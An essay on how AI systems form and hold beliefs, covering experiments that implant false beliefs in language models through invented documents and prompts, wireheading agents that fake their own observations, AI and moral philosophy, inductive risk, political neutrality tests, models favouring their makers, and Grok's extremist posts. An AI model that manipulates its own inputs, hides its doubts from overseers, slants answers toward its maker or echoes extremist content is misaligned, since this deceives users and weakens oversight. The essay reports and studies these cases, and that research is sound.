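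Their other example is Mercury, whose orbit differed very slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. This anomaly helped Einstein see that the theory was wrong. But it is easier to notice a conflict than to know which belief to change. Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by keeping Newton's laws and assuming an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he had predicted. He then tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein explained the anomaly in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier reported it.

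### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers can test whether language models repair such conflicts by giving them false beliefs on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The falsehoods ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
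| Event before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Researchers compared three methods of giving a model a false belief. The first was a prompt that made the most convincing case they could find for the falsehood. The second, mechanistic editing, directly changed the internal numbers that link a subject to a fact. The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true.

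To find out how deeply the model believed a falsehood, they measured three things:

- Generality is whether the model uses the falsehood in related tasks. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument.
- The third measure is whether the model's internal representation of the falsehood resembles its representation of things it really knows.

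Mechanistic editing did badly on all three. Prompting changed how the model handled related tasks, but the model often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. Training on documents worked best. The false law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehoods over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The model usually kept its belief and often tried to persuade Claude of it.

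Absurd falsehoods were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Plausibility also affected how probes of the model's internal state classified falsehoods. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of them. It missed all the falsehoods about events after the training text and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a falsehood, because the invented documents left other traces that the probe could have detected, such as an unusually high number of words expressing surprise.

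These results support the claim that facts are connected. A new law of gravity conflicts with most of physics, while a golfer's decision affects almost nothing else. The more probable the model considered a false answer beforehand, the more deeply it usually came to believe that answer.

But the results are evidence against the claim that models notice and repair conflicts. Slocum and colleagues also implanted falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. In one case it recalled that the common advice was to bake cakes at 350°F and still chose 450°F. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. It switched between the truth and the falsehood while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and when the falsehood was plausible, it usually switched from the truth to the falsehood.

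The invented documents had already resolved some of the conflicts by describing a world in which the falsehood was true, with background and supporting reasons. For a new law of gravity, such a description can explain whether the length of the year changes. The model may also have responded fairly sensibly, since 40,000 documents that agree look like strong evidence. But replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing all signs of authority, hardly changed what it believed.

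### Beliefs set by the prompt

A model can also learn to believe what its prompt states. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about falsehoods, with each document's falsehood stated in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new falsehoods in that part and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the model did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 falsehoods, and 86% after training on 10,000.

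Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared strongly when the prompt contained a falsehood. In the trained model, they appeared about as weakly as they did for a true statement. However, the trained model gave up its beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on a single falsehood. Rewarding it for not citing the prompt raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model might have learned to hide where a claim came from without believing it.

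Such a model could treat a claim as true in one conversation and false in the next, so asking whether it has lost a false belief makes sense only for a particular prompt. Models trained on a single falsehood lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. This is further evidence that beliefs are connected, but the falsehood damaged other beliefs instead of being corrected by them.

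### Whether stronger models resist better

Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the falsehoods in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models believed them at least as strongly as smaller ones. In a separate test on the GPT-4.1 series, the method worked best on the largest model. This may be because larger models learn more from each document, whether it is true or false.

All these models are weak by today's standards, and much weaker than the systems Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The researchers also stopped training soon after implanting the falsehoods, so the models never learned from the results of acting on them. A system that ran a bakery using false beliefs about baking would eventually burn a cake. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question beliefs they hold firmly, and that future training might change this. The experiments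 are good evidence that a model can reason well without correcting its beliefs, but they can't show how long a false belief would last in a system that kept testing its beliefs against the world.

### False beliefs that pay

The claim that true beliefs help with almost any goal may also have exceptions. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett ask whether natural selection ever favours false beliefs because they are useful.

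Many apparent examples of false belief are cautious behaviour. Suppose that an animal loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and 1,000 on average by staying near a snake. It should flee from a rustle in the grass whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. Most of its escapes may be unnecessary, but it can flee without believing that there is a snake. McKay and Dennett distinguish a cautious policy from a false belief in this way. A machine that stores its credences separately from the possible losses could have a credence of 0.002 that there is a snake and still flee.

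McKay and Dennett think the best candidates for useful false beliefs are positive illusions, such as people's inflated opinions of their own abilities and their children. These are harder to explain as policies, because the benefits may depend on sincere belief. Someone who really expects to succeed may try harder and persuade others more easily. A machine might benefit too if others could read its beliefs. For example, a system selling to a buyer who could inspect its internal estimates might get a better price if it sincerely overestimated what other buyers would pay.

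The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues more broadly in *The Case Against Reality* (2019) that evolution favours perceptions that track fitness over perceptions that track the truth. Suppose two animals need a moderate amount of salt and can see only two colours. The first sees red when there is less than half the maximum amount and green when there is more. The second sees green for the middle half of the range and red at both extremes. The first animal's colours don't help it choose, because each covers as many good amounts as bad ones. The second animal chooses well every time, although its colours don't tell it which of two places has more salt.

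One reply is that the second animal's perception isn't false, because its green accurately indicates a moderate amount of salt, which is the fact it needs. Its advantage also depends on its needs staying the same. If it needed a lot of salt on some days and very little on others, the first animal's colours would be more useful. In 2022, Berke and colleagues simulated evolution with changing goals and found that it favoured accurate perception. This matters for AI because a general-purpose system serves many goals. Critics add that Hoffman relies on the theory of evolution, which people discovered by trusting their perceptions.

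### Optimistic starting estimates

Designers sometimes give reinforcement learning programs false estimates of rewards on purpose. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between lever A, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B, which always gives 0.6. It pulls whichever lever has the higher estimate, starting with A if they are equal, and then replaces that lever's estimate with the reward it received.

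| Starting estimates | First pull | Second pull | Later pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for both | A pays 0.5 | A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4 | always A |
| 1 for both | A pays 0.5 | B, because 1 is more than 0.5; it pays 0.6 | always B |

Estimates of 0.4 leave the program permanently wrong about lever B. Estimates of 1 are further from the truth, but they lead the program to the evidence that corrects them, and after two pulls it is right about both levers.

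A program that represented its uncertainty would not need the false belief. Suppose it has learned that A gives a reward of 0.5 and thinks every reward from 0 to 1 is equally likely for B. Its average estimate for B is also 0.5, so it expects to lose nothing on average by trying B once. B has an even chance of being better than A, and if it is, the average improvement is 0.25. One try therefore raises the expected reward of each later pull by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This is the value of information that Good's theorem describes, and a program with an optimistic estimate can get some of it without doing the calculation.

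Whether the starting estimate of 1 is a belief depends on what else the program does with it. If the program would pay 0.9 for a single pull, it believes the lever pays 1, and this belief is false. If the number only determines which lever to try next, it is closer to an instruction to explore.

### Useful approximations

Newton's laws are useful although they aren't exactly true. For a car at motorway speed, relativity changes the passage of time by about five parts in a million billion. An engineer designing the car only has to believe that Newton's laws are accurate enough, which is true. They aren't accurate enough for satellite navigation, where ignoring relativity would add about 11 kilometres of error per day. A more capable system would probably keep using Newton's laws for cars and give up only the belief that they are exact.

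### Agents that choose their own inputs

Accurate information is less useful to a system that cares about what it observes and not about what is really happening. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI, with different goals:

| The agent wants | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
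|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Reward is part of what it observes, so it can set the reward to the maximum |
| Observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes | It is quicker to fake the observations than to reach the goal |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Yes | It can make them easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | No | The box can't teach it about the world outside |

The agent that wants reward doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its credence that it does, and let r be the average reward it would expect without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box once:

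P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, it uses the box at the latest when its credence passes 2/3.

None of these agents has to believe anything false. The reward-seeking agent can know that the box produces its reward, and it still receives its other information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations of the world with invented ones, so they no longer know what is happening outside and their old beliefs go out of date.

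Danger gives some of these agents a reason to learn the truth. If the environment can damage its program, a reward-seeking agent has to watch for threats to keep receiving reward. But avoiding danger can also preserve a false belief, as with the AIXI agent that never tests whether disobedience ends its rewards. Ring and Orseau describe a similar agent, which avoids an action because it expects the action to delete its program.

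As a remedy, Bill Hibbard suggests in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent should judge results by its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a room to be clean, and not just to look clean, gains nothing from a box that shows it a clean room. But the agent needs an accurate model. In Hibbard's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

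### Questions without feedback

A system that bakes cakes at the wrong temperature can discover its mistake by checking the cakes. If it is wrong about whether one may harm an innocent person to save five others, no observation will reveal the mistake. It can still look for conflicts among its own beliefs. For example, it might believe that saving the most lives is always permissible and that harming an innocent person never is. Giving up either belief would resolve the conflict, so the conflict alone doesn't show which one is false. Astronomers had a similar choice between revising Newton's laws and positing an unseen planet, but they could look for the planet with a telescope.

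In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The main reason is an analogy with humans, who know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, so developers who aimed directly at philosophical skill might do better. Philosophy also needs few experiments, and a world with superintelligent AI would have plenty of labour for inventing better methods.

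Bentham's Bulldog discusses two such methods. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders at each stage can recognize philosophy better than their own. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubts that this kind of grading would work well enough.

The second method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems to reason by different rules, which might give more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy.

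Bentham's Bulldog accepts that both methods could fail. Careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent, so a system with the wrong starting points could remain wrong. Two systems might make equally good forecasts but start from opposite moral intuitions, and Shulman's test would give no reason to prefer either. If both had instead learned the same intuitions from the same human writing, their agreement would be weak evidence that those intuitions are true.

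Human intuitions may also be unreliable. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection favored moral beliefs that helped people reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this creates problems for attempts to give AI systems the right values.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, is more pessimistic. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to its early difficulty drawing hands. Good examples of hands were scarce in the training data, as good examples of philosophy are. But hands are easier to fix, because anyone can spot a sixth finger, people understand how hands work, and developers can take more photographs, while philosophy has none of these advantages. Dai later noted that AI systems had become much better at drawing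 hands, as his explanation implies they would.

One commenter objected that people would notice if an AI system was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power. Dai replied that he was uncertain, so there was still a risk, and that AI systems might learn to make bad philosophical arguments persuasive. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers a more hopeful possibility. Williamson, a philosopher, thinks that philosophy is a science much like mathematics. If he is right, systems that improve at other sciences should probably improve at philosophy too.

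Training might make a system's philosophical beliefs worse. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai points out that a system that took moral realism seriously couldn't be sure that it ought to serve people, because objective morality might require something else. Training it to serve people reliably could therefore push it to reject moral realism, even if the arguments for moral realism were good. The system might also learn to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested that using separate systems for philosophical research and for following instructions might avoid the conflict.

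In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do philosophy as people do, but worries more about whether they will be inclined to. He also doubts that every ethical question has an objectively correct answer. For instance, people's existing moral practices may not determine whether using pigs in medical experiments is permissible, although people may still care how an AI system extends those practices. If there is no correct answer, a more capable system won't get closer to one, and its verdict will depend on whose way of reasoning it learned.

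## Values, political neutrality and point of view in AI answers

Most people would expect values to influence a verdict on using pigs in medical experiments, but values may also enter conclusions about plain facts, such as whether a drug contains a poison. Even a very careful reasoner may be unable to keep them out.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a classic version of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. He thought it too easy to say that scientists are human, or that somebody has to choose which problems to study. Neither point shows that values belong in the testing of a hypothesis. His own argument does concern testing:

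1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more confidence about the drug.

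A short calculation gives the level of confidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which here means accepting a hypothesis that is false, and let M be the cost of a miss, which means rejecting one that is true. With a credence of p in the hypothesis, accepting it has an average cost of (1 − p) × F and rejecting it has an average cost of p × M. Accepting is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the threshold is 999/1,000, or 0.999. If selling faulty buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. A manufacturer with a credence of 0.95 that each product is fine should therefore sell the buckles and hold back the drug. The exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed follow the same formula, with a missed correct answer counted as a loss of 1 point.

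Scientists often use a conventional threshold instead of working one out. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes, the usual significance levels, such as 5%, have no rigid theoretical justification. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

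### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine support a credence of 0.99 that it contains no active virus. A doctor vaccinating children might need 0.9999, while a vet vaccinating pet monkeys might need only 0.9. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, she gives one of them the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who needs less certainty. Jeffrey concluded that she should report 0.99 and let the doctor and the vet decide.

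This is good advice for an AI system, which answers millions of people with different purposes and often doesn't know those purposes. But Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports a credence of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the right credence is 0.99, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't look much like real science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

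Jeffrey seems right about belief, because having a credence of 0.99 is different from believing that 0.99 is the correct credence. But reporting a number is an action. A system that reports without checking another available source has in effect treated the check as not worth the delay, and whether that is right depends on the consequences of an error. A system that can only say "likely" or "very likely" must also choose which kind of error to risk when its credence is near the boundary, because it has to round up or down. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

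### Values in the data

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that values influence research long before anyone states a conclusion. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats the chemical dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classifying doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while classifying them as cancerous may lead to needless regulation. One of the re-examinations, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

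Jeffrey's method could in principle extend to the slides. Suppose 10 slides clearly show cancer and another 10 are doubtful, with a credence of 0.4 that each shows cancer. One pathologist might count 10 cancers and another 20, but a reasoner that keeps its credences expects 10 + 10 × 0.4 = 14. Douglas replies that scientists often can't estimate such numbers. For example, many studies take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for rare cancers, and nobody knows precisely how unreliable. Like Rudner, she adds that someone must judge whether an estimate of uncertainty is good enough.

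A machine can carry thousands of credences through a calculation, so the practical difficulty is smaller for it than for a pathologist. But part of the dispute was about what should count as liver cancer in a rat, which more careful arithmetic can't settle. Toxicologists also disagree about whether some carcinogens are harmless below a certain dose, and the same data can support different conclusions depending on the starting assumption.

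Values can help us decide which errors to guard against most carefully, but they cannot replace evidence, and Douglas explicitly distinguishes the two. For example, wishing that dioxin were safe is no reason to believe that it is.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

Pathologists can notice a doubtful slide more easily than an assumption their whole profession shares. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that the usual scientific methods are too weak to find such assumptions, because they mostly catch errors that only some researchers make. She proposes "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own social position as critically as their subject and begin their questions from the lives of people with little power.

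One of Harding's examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have done most of the work of caring for children, the old and the sick, which left men in powerful positions free for abstract work. Those men hardly saw the care as work, so they tended to treat it as part of nature. Starting from the women's lives raises questions that the men had no occasion to ask, such as why women do this work and how it affects the economy. Anyone, including men, can ask these questions, and Harding doesn't claim that starting from them guarantees a correct answer.

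In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) calls the ideal of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". An insect's eye, a human eye and a satellite camera each pick up some things and miss others, so she thinks observers should be accountable for the position they observe from. She also insists on a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of the real world, which separates her view from relativism. She complains that treating science as mere rhetoric had given feminists another excuse not to learn modern physics.

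Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, apply these ideas to language models. Calling a model biased implies that it departs from some standard, and they argue that no standard exists for much of what people use these models for. They think a model's answers come from a particular point of view, which depends on several layers of choices: the training text, the raters, the company's written rules, the instructions that a business adds and the conversation itself. For example, when the developers of one widely used collection of web text tried to filter out harmful material, they also removed much text in African-American English. They reject both the companies' implication that a model is neutral and one philosopher's suggestion that its answers come from everywhere because it has absorbed so many human points of view.

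*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry. If a model picks one reading of an ambiguous question, people miss a disagreement that might have exposed a hidden assumption.

Some answers are correct regardless of point of view. If a town received its charter in 1248, that date is correct whoever states it, and a program can check a mathematical proof without information about who wrote it or why. Murray-Rust and colleagues partly allow for this objection, since they accept that bias is a useful idea wherever a law or a benchmark sets a standard. Their case is strongest for political and cultural writing.

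Standpoint theorists can accept the objection without giving up much. Kukla (2008) describes the theory as holding that different standpoints give different access to objective truths. On that reading, a person's position affects which truths they find but does not change the truths themselves. A model could write a history of the town in which every date is correct but only landowners are mentioned, because only they appear in the records. Checking the dates would never reveal the omission, but a descendant of the town's servants might notice it at once, and anyone could then confirm it.

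### When balance misleads

Giving every side an equal hearing can make answers to factual questions less accurate. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists by then overwhelmingly held the first view. These articles therefore gave readers a false picture of the evidence.

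Stating the true numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many experts took each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling which questions experts agreed on and which they were divided on.

A language model that gives each side of every question one paragraph makes the same mistake as the newspapers. "Is the climate warming?" has an answer that the evidence supports, so a model that treats it as open is inaccurate. Presenting two sides of "Should the government tax carbon?" can be accurate, because the answer depends partly on how much weight to give to different people's losses. But it also depends on facts, such as how far a tax would reduce emissions, and a model can get those wrong even in a balanced essay.

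### Ways to define political neutrality

Even for questions about values, people mean different things by neutrality, and a bad model could pass each of the usual tests:

| Definition | Test | A bad model that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Send mirrored requests from opposite sides and compare the replies | One that argues equally well for a truth and a falsehood |
| Approval from both sides | Ask people on each side to rate the replies | One that tells both sides a falsehood they like |
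| Refusal to take sides | Look for political opinions in the replies | One that won't discuss politics at all |

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, measures whether a model treats opposing political views equally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument that the Democrats have the better healthcare policy, and the other might ask for the same argument for the Republicans. A language model then judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The main judge was a Claude model, so the small differences at the top mean little.

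OpenAI published a test in October 2025 that is closer to the third definition, though it also penalizes needless refusals. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The faults it measures include stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Newer models have since replaced most of the models covered by the two tests.

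*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the companies' tests for measuring only liberal or conservative slant and for not asking people what they think of the replies. It also calls the methods opaque, which seems unfair to Anthropic, which released its test for others to run.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, because people disagree about what is neutral and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce slants. But they cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it, including presenting several reasonable views, being open about a model's slant and giving people a choice of models with different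 slants. If neutrality comes in degrees, a model can still be faulted for being less neutral than others, even if no model can be completely neutral.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by the approval it gets. They first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers that remain, they choose the one whose approval from the two sides is closest to equal. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hate equally could count as neutral.

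To test this, they chose 20 American controversies that turn mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They collected 200 questions from posts on Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and obtained eight replies to each. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote one reply for each side and one "balanced" reply, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 people then stated their position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

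| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Four of the five models' ordinary replies got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Grok's got about equal approval from both sides, but the balanced replies did better with both. The balanced reply ranked as the most neutral on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of reply ranked first on more than 15%. On average, people's approval of a balanced reply was less than 10% lower than their approval of one that argued their own side, though on abortion it was 26% lower among people on the conservative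 side. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that there were no two sides to school vouchers because the supporters were simply wrong.

The study is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer. It doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since participants rated their approval and nobody checked the facts. Stray and colleagues suggest that each side will punish errors that favour the other. That might work for those errors, but neither side has a reason to punish a falsehood that both find comforting.

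Under this definition, whether an answer is neutral also depends on which groups rate it. An answer about slavery that slaveholders and abolitionists approved of equally in 1850 would have been neutral by this test, and enslaved people would have had no say unless someone had counted them as a side. Harding's question about whose lives an inquiry starts from therefore applies to the choice of raters too. Stray and colleagues defend neutrality as a practical way to have some sources that opposing groups all trust, and they don't claim that every AI system should be neutral.

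### Whether models protect their makers

A model might be even-handed between two political parties and still favour the company that built it. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty* with 206 news stories that were embarrassing to one of seven AI companies. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 kinds of request, such as summarising the story or advising whether to cancel a subscription or whether the company needed new leaders. Other language models then scored how favourable each reply was to the company in the story, without being told who had made the model they were judging.

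A simple average would be misleading, because some companies' scandals are milder than others' and some models are more favourable about every company. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about its own stories after allowing for both differences. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model was always as favourable as possible about its maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else.

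| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no favouritism. The judges scored replies from 1 to 5, so xAI's result amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A reader would hardly notice differences this small in one conversation, but they could matter when millions of people ask the same model about its maker.

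Claude models sometimes told the user that their analysis deserved some scepticism because Anthropic had made them. No other company's models did this. But Claude models seemed more willing to doubt bad news about Anthropic. A keyword search for suspicions that a story was invented flagged 22% of their replies about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies.

The experiment doesn't reveal the cause. A company might deliberately train its models to protect it, or do so accidentally, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the tendency on its own. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's published guidelines tell Claude to be cautious about harming the company's reputation through its own actions. The same guidelines say that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, so they could support either reading.

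The scores also measure the difference between replies, not their accuracy, so a model could get a high score by being fair to its maker and too harsh on competitors. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model tested showed the least favouritism or tied for the least. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

### Grok and the aim of maximal truth-seeking

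xAI had the highest score for favouritism, although it describes its model Grok as an attempt at a "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral system. The company belongs to Elon Musk, who had complained that other chatbots were too left-wing. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the posts and apologized. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update had told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of those posts, and neither instruction helps a model find out what is true.

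Later that week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. xAI changed Grok's instructions to require independent analysis. When Finke and Casper later gave a newer Grok a story about this episode, it called the behaviour a passing quirk and praised xAI for fixing it openly and quickly.

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, September 2025) describes another case. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The question doesn't name a standard for ranking threats, so it is hard to call either answer false. The change brought Grok closer to its owner's opinion without any new evidence about threats.

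xAI's defenders can point to results in its favour. Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test of equal treatment, and Grok 4.1 had the smallest gap between the two sides' approval in the study by Stray and colleagues. One participant in that study liked that Grok gave a direct answer about gun control and didn't sugar-coat it. xAI has also published Grok's instructions since May 2025, so outsiders can see some of the changes it makes.

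Critics can answer that small average gaps hide large swings. Stray and colleagues found that Grok's answers leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Its answers were rarely among the best available for both sides. In November 2025, Grok's replies to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts. None of these results measures whether Grok is truth-seeking, which would require checking its answers against the facts.

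### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to require objectivity through its purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan and not to distort answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of these.

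In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Companies must supply documents such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report bad answers. Under the order, a company that loses a contract for breaking the principles may also have to pay for shutting its system down.

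Supporters of the order can argue that any buyer may insist on accurate products, and that the problem was real. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Almost any theory of good reasoning would support the demand to acknowledge uncertainty. The order also regulates only what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

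Critics can reply that an order against ideology should not single out one side's ideas as dogma. Officials who decide whether a model is "truth-seeking" have political interests, and a company that fears losing a contract may avoid true statements that those officials dislike. The two principles can also conflict, because an accurate answer sometimes favours one party. Few companies want to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so the government's preferences could also affect what the public reads.

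The order lets developers build in ideological judgments if a user asks for them or can readily see them, which weakens the charge that it demands a view from nowhere. A company could therefore comply by disclosing its model's slant, which is close to what Murray-Rust and colleagues recommend. But a company can only disclose a slant it knows about. Finke and Casper needed more than 4,600 replies from Anthropic's models alone to measure a small slant, which a model description or acceptable use policy would not have revealed.
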